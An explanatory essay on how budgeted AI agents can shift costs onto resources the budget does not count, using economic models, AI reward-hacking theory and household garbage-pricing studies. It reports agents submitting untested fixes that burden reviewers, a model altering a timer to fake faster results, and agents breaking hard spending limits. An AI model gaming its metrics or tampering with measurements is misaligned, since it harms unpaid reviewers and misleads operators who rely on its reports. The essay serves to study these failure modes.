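# How AI Agents on a Budget Shift Costs onto Resources the Budget Does Not Count

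## Budgets, units and uncounted resources

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or contacting others. Whoever runs an agent usually sets it a budget, which limits the text it may process, the money it may spend, the requests it may send or the time it may take. Most tasks also use resources that the budget doesn't count, such as the attention of the colleague who checks the result or the capacity of a website that the agent reads. An agent may reduce its use of budgeted resources by using more of these uncounted ones. The budget then shows a saving, even when the task used more resources overall.

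### Agents and their budgets

A coding agent starts from a description of a fault in a program and works in rounds. In each round, a language model reads the whole record so far (the request, its own earlier output and the results of every command) and writes a response that usually ends in another command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the record for the next round. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models this way on 500 real faults from public software projects. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes.

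Costs of this size are also hard to predict. Some runs used thirty times as many tokens as other runs on the same task. When the researchers asked the models to forecast their own token use, the forecasts were consistently too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may forecast better. A user who cannot predict the bill can at least cap it, and companies want the same protection for a whole workforce. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says its coding agent Claude Code costs an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and less than $30 for 90% of users.

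Every budget needs a unit to count, a meter that records how much has been used and by whom, and a rule that attaches consequences to the reading. The rule may be a cap, which is a fixed limit, or a price, which is a charge for each unit. In the spending controls that Anthropic provides for companies, for instance, the unit is the US cent and an administrator sets a cap per day, week or month. A developer who exceeds any one of these caps can send no further requests. A developer who has used only 40% of a weekly cap has no reason yet to save, whereas a price gives the same reason to save on the first token as on the last.

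Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a softer limit, an advisory token allowance for the whole task that covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. The model sees a running countdown of the allowance while it chooses its next step, so the count itself influences how the agent works.

Recording who used a resource is harder than recording how much was used. In versions of Claude Code before 2.1.222, a single call to an outside tool server made the usage screen attribute every later request to that server. Attribution is harder still when one agent's action creates work for someone else. Charging the initiator means recording the resources used by that work against the agent that caused it, whoever does the work.

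### From tokens to money

Providers sell tokens at several rates. Input tokens are the text the model reads. Output tokens are the text it writes, and they cost more because the model has to produce them one at a time. Since an agent re-reads its whole record every round, providers also store the processed form of recently read text and charge much less for reading it again. These discounted tokens are called cached input tokens. Reasoning tokens are output that the model produces on the way to an answer. OpenAI hides them from the customer and bills them at the output rate. An example in OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning and 162 are the visible answer. Reasoning can therefore use up an output cap before the answer begins, and the customer then pays for a reply with no text in it.

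OpenAI gives the conversion to money as a simple sum:

charge = (fresh input × input rate) + (cached input × cached rate) + (output × output rate)

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, costs $8 per million tokens for input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output, according to Anthropic's product page. Suppose an agent using it reads 100,000 fresh tokens, re-reads 2 million cached ones over its rounds and writes 15,000. The bill is $0.80 + $0.40 + $0.60 = $1.80, excluding a charge for putting text into the cache. Cached tokens make up 95% of the tokens but 22% of the bill.

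At the rates in OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, the same quantities would cost $3.75 on GPT-6 Astra and $0.55 on GPT-6.1 Sol. An agent can therefore stay within a budget of two million tokens while exceeding a budget of two dollars, or the reverse. Re-reading can also be the largest expense despite its discount. In runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest item at every stage of the work, in both tokens and dollars. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, calls the growing record a "context snowball".

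### One bug, two routes

Suppose an agent can take either of two routes to fix a bug, and both eventually succeed. On route A, it tests the fix carefully before submitting it. This uses $1.80 of tokens, 10 minutes on test servers that the whole team shares, and 5 minutes of a human reviewer's time to read a working fix. On route B, the agent submits its first plausible fix untested, using $0.30 of tokens. The shared servers then spend 40 minutes on it, mostly on versions that fail, and the reviewer spends 45 minutes working out what is wrong and getting it corrected.

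Adding these up requires exchange rates, the weights that convert each resource into the unit of a common budget. Suppose a server minute is worth $0.01 and a reviewer minute $1. These figures are invented, but the server rate is realistic, since OpenAI charges the equivalent of 0.6 cents a minute for a small rented machine and 2.4 cents for one with four times the memory.

| | Route A: tested fix | Route B: untested fix |
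|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $1.80 | $0.30 |
| Test servers | 10 min = $0.10 | 40 min = $0.40 |
| Reviewer | 5 min = $5.00 | 45 min = $45.00 |
| Full cost | $6.90 | $45.70 |

Route B costs $1.50 less than route A in tokens but $38.80 more in total. If the operator caps token spending at $1, an agent that stays within its budget can only take route B. A $2 cap would allow both routes, but an agent that prefers the smaller token bill would still take B. Putting a price or a cap on reviewer minutes could change that.

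The reviewer's pay hardly affects which route is cheaper overall. Route B would have the lower total cost only if the reviewer's time were worth less than three cents a minute, or $1.80 an hour.

### Displacement and what resembles it

Server minutes and reviewer minutes are unmetered resources here, meaning valuable things the agent can use up without reducing its budget. Whether a resource is unmetered depends on the budget in question. The team that runs the test servers may log every minute of their use, but the servers are still unmetered for the agent as long as the log doesn't affect its budget. Displacement means using an uncounted resource in place of a counted one, so that the recorded cost falls while the full cost may rise. From route A to route B, the recorded cost falls by $1.50 and the unrecorded cost rises by $40.30, so the full cost rises by $38.80.

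The definition includes the words "may rise" because some shifts are harmless or even sensible. Judging a particular shift means asking who bears the cost and whether the full cost rises. If one company pays for the tokens, the servers and the reviewer, route B loses that company money, and it has good reason to loosen the token cap once it adds up the full cost. If the reviewer is an unpaid volunteer on an open-source project, the company that runs the agent comes out ahead on route B, while the volunteer does 45 minutes of work under a budget they never agreed to. The company's own accounts won't show that work, however carefully they are kept. The full cost can also fall while the wrong person pays, as when an agent saves a dollar of computation by drawing five cents' worth of traffic from a hobbyist's website.

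Waste also makes an agent expensive, but it differs from displacement. It means using more of a counted resource than the task needs. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every problem and found that the most expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, while accuracy peaked at intermediate cost and then levelled off. Removing an unnecessary second view of a file lowers the recorded cost and the full cost by the same amount, because it shifts no work elsewhere. A falling token bill is therefore not evidence of displacement without a check of the other resources. The same data hint that trimming can go too far. The cheapest runs were somewhat less accurate than the next cheapest, and someone has to deal with a wrong fix.

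Meter tampering means making the meter record less than the agent used. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that a model asked to make a program run faster had altered the timer, so its readings no longer measured the program's speed. On route B, the token meter is correct to the cent. An operator can defend against tampering by putting the meter where the agent cannot reach it, but this does not prevent displacement.

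Legitimate delegation looks the same as displacement on the token meter. Suppose a bug report leaves open which of two behaviours the user wants, and the code doesn't settle it. An agent that guesses will be wrong half the time and have to repeat route A, which adds an expected $3.45. Asking the user takes one minute and costs $1. This moves work onto an unmetered person, but it lowers the full cost, and the person doing the work is the one who wants the bug fixed. Asking the same user which file contains the faulty function would be displacement, because the agent could find it with five cents of tokens.

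Anthropic advises Claude Code users to have the agent propose a plan and ask for their approval before it changes any code, to avoid expensive rework. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of how a task's wording affects the number of tokens an agent uses, found that careful specification substantially reduces token use on some tasks. That measure leaves out the time the user needs to write the specification.

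### Goodhart's law

The general problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once someone uses it to steer people or systems. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A University of Cambridge page on the law quotes an encyclopaedia's explanation that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets". This is close to displacement, because a central bank that restrains one kind of asset encourages business to move into another kind that its figures do not cover.

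Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four mechanisms. In each, a "regulator" uses a proxy to pursue a goal, and optimisation destroys the statistical link between the proxy and the goal. With a token budget, the operator is the regulator, a low full cost is the goal, and the token bill is the proxy.

- **Regressional.** The proxy is the goal plus some noise, so whoever selects on the proxy selects partly for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the example of picking basketball players by height alone. An operator who tries ten agents and keeps the one with the smallest token bill gets an agent that is partly efficient and partly good at leaving work to others.
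- **Extremal.** Selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, like winds so strong that the gauge reads too low. Among agents that all test their fixes, a smaller token bill probably does mean less waste. Squeeze the bill further and the testing goes.
- **Causal.** The regulator's own intervention breaks the link. A planner who sites windmills by a model of wind speed, and builds enough of them, changes the wind.
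- **Adversarial.** Another actor, with goals of its own, breaks the link.

Displacement belongs under the adversarial heading, and more narrowly under what Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. The name comes from a story, probably untrue, that the authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator ties the agent's incentives to a metric that also depends on another cause, which the regulator ignored or assumed was constant, and the agent changes that cause. In the bug example, the ignored cause is the share of the work that the agent leaves to other people. The operator assumed that fixes would arrive tested, which would have made the token bill a decent guide to the full cost.

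The word "adversarial" sounds more hostile than necessary, because the agent on route B may have no wish to burden the reviewer. It is enough that its incentives include tokens and omit the reviewer. There are theorems on when an optimiser will run down whatever its objective omits. In the regressional case, even this incentive is unnecessary. An operator who keeps choosing the agent that uses the fewest tokens can end up with one that shifts the burden onto uncounted resources, although no agent ever responded to a budget.

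The harm from a tight token budget depends on how much it increases the use of resources that nobody records. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They proved that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Long tails, in which very large gaps are rare but not vanishingly so, favour the strong form. With a token budget, the gap is the unrecorded resource use. If a skimped fix never took a reviewer more than a few minutes, cutting tokens further would soon stop helping but would do little harm. If one skimped fix in a hundred occupies a whole team for a week, cutting tokens further is harmful, and a trial of thirty such fixes would miss the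 problem about three times in four.

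## Why agents use up what is not counted

Economists studied this problem in workplaces long before AI agents had token budgets. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover. Factory piece rates create a similar incentive, because workers can produce more items by taking less care over each one or by neglecting shared machines.

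### Paying for one task out of two

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer hires a worker who divides time between several tasks. An hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. Suppose there are two tasks, and the employer can measure and pay for only one. Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one is no more tiring and brings in more pay, so the worker moves every hour.

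Holmstrom and Milgrom apply their model to a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of these. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to spend all of their time on it. With a fixed wage, the builder still does that certain amount of work and is willing to divide it between tasks as the homeowner asks, because no task pays more than another. The best contract in the model therefore has no bonus, even though the homeowner can measure punctuality.

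This depends on the tasks competing for attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best rate of pay on the measured task, with this numerator:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task's own cost rises. The best rate is lower when the tasks are substitutes (C₁₂ is positive) and higher when they are complements, meaning that doing one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative).

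Pressure to save tokens can lead a coding agent to use more of the reviewer's time or less. Skipping the tests saves tokens but leaves more work for the reviewer, so tokens and the reviewer's time are substitutes in this case. Reproducing the bug before editing any code can prevent several wrong attempts, which saves both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered what an employer can do besides changing the pay. The employer can give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, but this is impossible when the two "tasks" are the speed and quality of the same piece of work. The employer can also forbid an activity outright, since a ban on personal phone calls is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. Similarly, if nobody can measure how much of maintainers' time an AI agent's messages take, a rule could forbid the agent from messaging them at all.

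### An objective that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how bad the outcome can get when an AI system's objective leaves out some of what a human wants. They describe the world by L attributes, and the human wants more of each. The human gives the agent a proxy objective that depends on only J of them, where J < L.

Resource use fits this model if we measure it as the amount left over. In the bug example, the attributes are unspent token money, unused server minutes and unused reviewer minutes, so L = 3. A token budget counts only the first, so J = 1. If a reviewer has a free hour, route A, the tested fix, leaves 55 of the 60 minutes unused, and route B, the untested fix, leaves 15.

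The model has four other parts:

- **Feasibility.** A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises with every attribute. At the limit, having more of one attribute means having less of another.
- **Floors.** Each attribute i has a minimum, bᵢ. For unspent reviewer minutes it is zero.
- **Utility.** The human's true utility U rises with every attribute.
- **Optimisation.** The proxy rises strictly with each attribute it covers and ignores the others. The agent changes the state gradually and approaches the highest proxy value that is feasible.

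By Theorem 1, every omitted attribute is at its floor in any state s\* where this process settles. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose the process has settled at s\*, but one omitted attribute is still above its floor. Say the reviewer has 15 minutes left.
2. Take a little of that attribute away. Since C rises with every attribute, C is now strictly below zero, which leaves some room.
3. Use part of the room to raise an attribute that the proxy covers, such as unspent token money. Because C is continuous, a small enough rise is feasible.
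4. The proxy ignores the reviewer's loss and registers the gain in tokens, so the new state has a higher proxy value than s\*.
5. But the process ends at the highest feasible proxy value, so s\* was not where it ended.

This proof does not use the true utility U. The agent uses up the reviewer's last minute even if doing so saves only a hundredth of a cent in tokens, whether or not that minute is worth anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore remark that the end state may not be bad.

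Theorem 2 shows that, for any proxy of this kind and any level of utility u, however low, optimisation eventually brings the human down to u or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true if and only if, for every u, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. Falling marginal value and rising opportunity cost, along with some technical conditions, are enough to ensure compactness. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a recommendation system trades off advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two of the four the proxy covers, total utility eventually falls below its starting level.

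Two of these conditions matter for a token budget. One is the floor, the lowest level to which an uncounted resource can fall. A single reviewer with a free hour can lose at most that hour, or $60 at $1 a minute. Far more can be lost from the pool of volunteer time across thousands of open-source projects.

The other is compactness, which fails if tokens and reviewer minutes trade at a constant rate and each keeps a constant value. Harm is then no longer guaranteed for every possible proxy, but a token budget can still cause it if a reviewer minute is worth more than it saves. In the bug example, each extra reviewer minute on route B cost a dollar and saved about three cents, after allowing for the extra server time.

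Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies, one of which is for the agent to hold every omitted attribute constant while it improves the proxy. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. A coding agent under this rule could cut its token bill only in ways that still left the reviewer with 55 minutes. They acknowledge that this is difficult because the list of things to hold constant is large and partly unknown.

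Alternatively, the human could update the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help against an agent that will use up a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the best policy for such an agent is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which takes from omitted attributes only what it needs for its gains. With an efficient agent, a proxy raises true utility if it covers the attributes the human currently values most relative to how much of the constraint they use, as long as the state stays near its starting point. The human has to choose the attributes again before the state moves further. In the bug example, the operator would count reviewer minutes before tokens, then check whether reviewer minutes are still the scarcest resource. Checking once a quarter would be too slow if the agent's behavior changes within a day.

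### Dividing a fixed number of tokens

The agent in that model changes the whole state of the world. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) starts from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with limited effort and replaces the worker with an AI system. The new model has five axioms.

1. The quality of a piece of work has N dimensions, at least two.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, with K smaller than N.
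3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. Total effort is limited to some budget B.
5. With T tools that can be combined, N is at least T + α × T(T − 1)/2, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact.

The agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the quality dimensions, with diminishing returns to effort on each. Let wᵢ be the value of dimension i to the principal, the person the agent works for, and rᵢ its weight in the evaluation. Let λ, between 0 and 1, measure how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the aims it has absorbed from the principal. The agent then puts weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ on a dimension the evaluation covers, and only (1 − λ)wᵢ on one it does not.

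According to Proposition 1, the agent never puts more effort into an uncovered dimension than the ideal allocation would, and it puts in strictly less wherever both allocations are above zero. The total value is lower than the same effort could have produced. The proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight on each dimension to its true weight, which Wang and Huang call the distortion index, Dᵢ. This index equals 1 − λ for every uncovered dimension and is larger for every covered one, so effort moves towards what the evaluation covers.

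Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens to divide between writing a plausible fix, which the evaluation covers, and testing it, which the evaluation does not. Both matter equally, so w = 1 for each. With r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the index is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 for writing and 0.5 for testing. If quality grows with the square root of effort, effort is proportional to the square of the index, so the agent spends 80,000 tokens on writing and 20,000 on testing. The ideal split is 50,000 each, so total quality is about 5% lower than it could be.

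The example also shows that one of Wang and Huang's corollaries is wrong to treat an index above 1 as the sign of too much effort, since writing has an index of exactly 1 and still gets 30,000 tokens too many. Only how a dimension's index compares with the others matters, and even the ranking is reliable only if the principal values the dimensions equally. A software library, *reward-lens* (2026), uses the same name for a different formula, which omits λ and gives a dimension that no test covers the maximum score of 1.

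Wang and Huang go too far when they also argue that a single overall score covers just one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator. A score that adds up every dimension at its true weight is a single number, and an agent that maximised it would reach the ideal allocation. The proposition applies to scores that leave dimensions out. A dollar budget that charged for tokens, servers and reviewers at the right exchange rates would cover all three, though someone would have to find those rates and build a way to measure the use of each resource.

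Under the fifth axiom, evaluation covers a smaller share of the dimensions as the agent gets more tools (Proposition 2). If one in five pairs of tools interacts, 10 tools produce at least 19 dimensions and 100 tools produce at least 1,090. With one check per tool, an evaluation team covers at most 53% of the dimensions for 10 tools and 9% for 100. To keep covering the same share, the team would have to increase spending with the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang think no organisation will sustain.

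The growth depends on α staying constant. If each new tool interacts with only three or four others, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of tools, and the number of checks can grow at the same rate. Proposition 1 also counts every dimension equally, so it doesn't establish that the uncovered 91% matters much. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion must exceed any given level once there are enough tools. That conclusion requires distortion to increase steadily as coverage falls, which Proposition 1 does not prove. As a test, they propose giving one model progressively larger sets of tools and measuring its quality on dimensions that the evaluation does not cover.

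### When the premises hold

All three models apply only when resources can replace one another. Even then, an omission does damage only if what it leaves out is large enough. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a cleaning robot and three rooms of equal value. If the robot is asked to clean the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never prefers a worse result. If it is asked to clean only the attic, it can prefer a worse result, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. In this example, an omission is safe if everything left out is worth no more than any single item that remains. Leaving out server minutes in the bug example would have been similarly safe if the budget had missed nothing else, because Route B used 30 cents more of them but saved $1.50 in tokens, which would have made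 it the better route.

Simulations also suggest that harm is far from inevitable. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on imperfect proxies in small artificial environments and found that true performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They built most of their proxies by blending the true objective with a random one, so the figure does not predict how often this would happen with token budgets. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an incomplete proxy can still improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing the same proxy causes catastrophe.

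Another premise is that the agent economises, and the evidence for this is weak. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 304 tasks with a budget and a price on every action, such as 22 units for reading a document, 260 for a deep research tool and 520 for paging a human. When the budget of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, was raised from below the cost of the expensive research to above it, the share of tasks on which the model paid for the research rose from 0% to about 3%. Two other models instead overspent on tasks that a cheap search could solve, Claude Sonnet on 74% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99%.

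Agents are also poor at judging how much they will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models at each step of a task how much of their budget the rest would take. In all four test environments, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. On attempts that eventually failed, the models still mostly predicted success after using 60% of the budget. In *$R^3$-Bench* (2026), where several problems share one budget, models under strong pressure tend to exhaust it on the wrong problems, while under moderate pressure they more often stop after partial progress.

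These models are older than the best ones on sale at the end of 2026. A budget stated in the prompt gives agents like them only a weak motive to save, and they will probably overspend at least as often as they shift costs onto resources the budget does not count. The motive can also come from outside the run, because operators keep using the agents that run up small bills and developers can train agents under pressure to cut costs.

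Finally, the results weaken if the agent itself gives some weight to the omitted resource. In Wang and Huang's model this means a λ close to zero, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's it is the work people do without extra pay. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game in which an agent can answer a question for its own reward or pay to uncover a hazard that threatens another agent. Uncovering the hazard always benefits the team, but the agent receives only a share of that benefit. Malenfant varied the share and the cost over 3,015 decisions per model.

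GPT-5.6 Sol followed its private incentive almost exactly. It paid in 0% of cases just below the point where paying became worthwhile for it, and in 100% just above. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46.3% of the decisions where it stood to lose, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%. All three could correctly identify the option with the higher payoff.

Fable 5's generosity did not carry over to a version where both agents played the whole game without scripted partners. There it uncovered the hazard 55.6% of the time when doing so was free, 5.6% of the time at a cost of 0.15, and never at 0.40. An operator who relies on an agent to be considerate of reviewers would need to test that behavior under the agent's actual budget and workflow.

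### A cap is not a price

Theorem 1 assumes a proxy that rises strictly with every token saved. A price on tokens gives the agent such a proxy, but a cap alone does not. Step 4 of the proof fails below the cap because the agent gains nothing by using a minute of the reviewer's time to save tokens.

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100, which illustrates a cap that does not bind. A token cap that loose should cause no displacement. With a $2 cap on the bug, an agent that has no preference for a smaller bill can take route A for $1.80 and has no motive to burden the reviewer.

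A $1 cap does bind, so the agent has to spend 80 cents less on tokens. It then has reason to shift work only until it fits under the cap, whereas under Theorem 1 it would use every minute the reviewer has. The shift can still be large, since fitting under the cap adds 40 minutes of review if route B is the only alternative. Economists describe a binding cap by its shadow price, the value to the agent of one more unit of the capped resource, which is zero when the cap doesn't bind. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found that agents frequently broke hard limits even when their prompts kept them informed of the costs, so software has to enforce a cap for it to bind reliably.

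Wang and Huang's model assumes that the agent always uses its whole budget, since more effort always improves its score. The model predicts how the agent divides its tokens, but not how many it should be allowed. In the worked example, halving the budget leaves 40,000 tokens for writing and 10,000 for testing. The split stays at four to one and the distortion index does not change, but the agent does half as much of the testing that saves the reviewer work.

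When nobody can measure the reviewer's time, the budget could be set like the fixed wage of Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder. The closest equivalent is a cap loose enough for careful work, with no reward for finishing below it and an instruction to test the fix. This gives up some savings on tokens, and it works only if the agent follows the instruction without being rewarded for it. The effect of an advisory allowance with a visible countdown, like Anthropic's, may depend on how the agent treats it. An agent that treats it as a ceiling has no reason to skimp until the allowance is nearly used up, while one that tries to finish with plenty left economises from the first token, as if each token used lowered its reward.

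## Charging for rubbish by the bag

The models so far predict what happens to uncounted resources when someone puts a price on a counted one. In 1992, two economists were able to measure this with household rubbish. The city of Charlottesville, Virginia, had always paid for rubbish collection out of taxes, so an extra bag cost a household nothing. On 1 July it began charging by volume, at 80 cents for each 32-gallon (about 120-litre) bag or can. Residents paid by buying stickers, and the collectors left behind any bag without one. Recycling stayed free and voluntary.

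### Weighing before and after

Fullerton and Kinnaman (1996), in *Household Responses to Pricing Garbage by the Bag*, treated the change as a natural experiment, because the new price came from the city council and not from anything the households did. They wrote to 400 households and got complete data from 75. For four weeks in May and June, and for another four in September, they weighed each household's rubbish and recycling early on collection mornings. They also counted containers. Before the charge, this meant estimating how many 32-gallon cans the rubbish would fill, and afterwards it meant counting stickers. An earlier version of the study, Fullerton and Kinnaman's *Household Demand for Garbage and Recycling Collection* (1994), gives these averages:

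| Per person per week | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of rubbish | 10.89 lb | 9.37 lb | −14% |
| Containers of rubbish | 0.73 | 0.46 | −37% |
| Weight of recycling | 3.69 lb | 4.27 lb | +16% |

The number of bags the city counted fell by more than a third, while the total weight of rubbish fell by a seventh. Landfill costs depend much more on weight than on the number of bags.

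### Packing and recycling

Most of the gap comes from packing. If people had filled their bags as before, a 14% fall in weight would have reduced the number of containers from 0.73 to 0.63. The rest of the fall, to 0.46, came from fuller or larger containers, so about three-fifths of the saving on stickers did not come from throwing away less. In Seattle, one of the first cities to charge this way, people called packing rubbish down the Seattle Stomp. Tighter packing does not help the city, because the collection trucks compact the rubbish anyway.

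A quarter of the households told Fullerton and Kinnaman that they had not tried to reduce their rubbish. Its weight fell by only 0.05 pounds per person per week, but these households still put out 0.25 fewer containers per person. Some of them may have put one sticker on a bigger can. Either way, the sticker count was correct, so this was not meter tampering. Households had found that the stickers counted containers rather than the amount of rubbish in them. The harm was small, mainly the effort of stamping rubbish down and about 13 cents per person per week in lost sticker revenue.

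Recycling, the response the city wanted, rose by 0.58 pounds per person per week, which is 38% of the fall in rubbish. This increase may not hold for the whole city, where recycling collections fell from 2.74 to 2.46 pounds per person after the charge began. That drop was in old newspapers, and the local waste authority could not explain it. The 75 households were volunteers in single-family homes, with higher incomes than the city average, and they already recycled more than their neighbours.

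### Looking for the dumpers

Dumping is displacement, because someone else pays to empty the skip or clear the roadside. Few people would admit to it, so Fullerton and Kinnaman did not ask about it directly. Their questionnaire listed legal ways to cut down on rubbish (recycling, composting, buying goods with less packaging) and an "other" option. They suspected a household of dumping only if it chose "other" and put out no rubbish during the four weeks in September.

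Four households met both conditions. The economists subtracted each household's extra recycling and an estimate of its extra composting from the weight of its rubbish before the charge, and treated the rest as dumped. This came to 13.38 pounds per person per week in those households. Averaged over the whole sample, it was 0.42 pounds, or 28% of the fall in rubbish at the kerb. When they dropped the questionnaire condition and counted every household that had stopped putting out rubbish, three more qualified and the share rose to 43%.

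These percentages are uncertain. Each of the four households accounts for about seven percentage points of the 28%, so misjudging one would change that figure noticeably. The figure may be too high, because a household that took its rubbish to work with the employer's permission would count as a dumper, although it did little harm. It may also be too low, because the test misses anyone who put out one bag and dumped another, and people who dump rubbish had good reason to refuse to take part.

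Other evidence makes it very likely that some dumping took place, though it doesn't help establish how much. Two-fifths of the households had noticed more litter since the charge began, department stores locked their skips, and a court convicted someone who kept using a commercial skip after a warning.

The amount of dumping can determine whether the charge is worth having. Fullerton and Kinnaman valued the reduction in rubbish at $3.14 per person per year. If administration and enforcement cost 10% of the sticker price, or $2.64, the charge is worthwhile. But if the suspected dumpers used commercial skips, their rubbish still reached a landfill. Under that assumption, with the 28% estimate, the benefit falls to $2.19 and the cost rises to $2.76, so the charge is no longer worthwhile. This calculation leaves out the cost of cleaning up rubbish dumped in the woods.

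### Charging by weight

Charging by weight gives households no reason to pack their bags tighter, though it requires scales on the trucks and more complex billing. West Cork in Ireland introduced a charge of €0.23 per kilogram in January 2003. Scott and Watson (2006), in *Introduction of Weight-Based Charges for Domestic Solid Waste Disposal*, compared the rubbish of 293 households in the year before and the year after. The total fell 45%, from 282 tonnes to 155. They estimated the weights for 17% of collection days, and the council opened a few more recycling points during the year.

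Economists measure such responses by price elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in price. The elasticity for the weight of rubbish was −0.27 in West Cork, which charged by weight, but only −0.08 in Charlottesville, which charged by the bag. Charlottesville's elasticity for volume was −0.23, so households in the two places seem to have responded about equally strongly to the quantity they were charged for.

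This suggests that weight is the better unit, but Dutch evidence is less clear. *Cost savings in unit-based pricing of household waste* (Dijkgraaf and Gradus, 2004) found that charging by the bag worked as well as charging by weight and was much cheaper to administer. Both did far better than charges based on bin size or on how often the bin was emptied. One likely reason is that stamping has a limit, and once a bag is as full as it can be, the only legal way to save another sticker is to put out less rubbish.

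Charging by weight does not stop people from moving their waste elsewhere. One person in West Cork reported putting garden waste through a waste disposal unit and washing it down the drain, which made the bin lighter but added to the load on the sewage works.

### Why other places found less dumping

Most later evidence suggests less dumping than in Charlottesville. In Tinglev, a Danish municipality that charged by weight, residual waste fell by 58% and the authorities saw no sign of burning or dumping, according to Scott and Watson's review. In the Netherlands, Dijkgraaf and Gradus found no effect on the waste collected in neighbouring municipalities. In *Heterogeneous effects of waste pricing policies*, a study of about 3,600 Italian municipalities, Valente concludes that adverse effects "seem a bigger fear than reality", and cites an American finding that dumping lasts three months or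 less and affects 3% of municipalities. The results were more mixed in an early survey of officials in 14 American communities that charged by the bag. Four reported significant problems with dumping, four minor ones and six none.

Timing could explain part of the difference. Fullerton and Kinnaman did their second weighing in the third month of the charge, when dumping may have been near its peak. Enforcement may matter too, since Italian towns use locked bins, camera traps and drones. Tinglev also set up recycling centres before it began charging, but Charlottesville already collected recycling from the kerb, so better alternatives to dumping cannot be the whole explanation.

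Tinglev's charge also applied only above 3 kilograms a fortnight, so a household gained nothing by cutting its rubbish below that. Fullerton and Kinnaman calculated that a similar rule in Charlottesville, with every household paying for at least one bag a week, would reduce dumping by 83%. It would also shrink the reduction in rubbish from 1.52 to 1.04 pounds per person per week, because the third of households already putting out one bag or less would have no reason to cut back. The 83% is partly due to the method, which could only detect households that put out nothing.

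These studies may also have missed some dumping. Waste that doesn't turn up in the next town's bins may have been left in a ditch or burned in a fireplace. Dijkgraaf and Gradus acknowledged in an earlier version of their study, *Cost savings of unit-based pricing of household waste* (2003), that unit pricing may lead to dumping and that evidence on it was scarce. In Tinglev and in Bogense, another Danish municipality that charged by weight, commercial waste rose after the change, and nobody could tell whether households were putting their rubbish in with it or the older statistics were unreliable.

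Valente's data have a similar weakness. The largest social benefits in the study come from "waste avoidance", measured as a fall in the total rubbish and recycling collected. Rubbish that someone burned would also count as avoided. Valente left out southern Italy partly because illegal disposal distorts the figures there.

Usually only a minority of people probably respond by dumping their rubbish, and the dumping often fades, especially where legal alternatives are easy and someone is watching. The evidence that dumping is near zero is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because most of them did not measure dumping itself.

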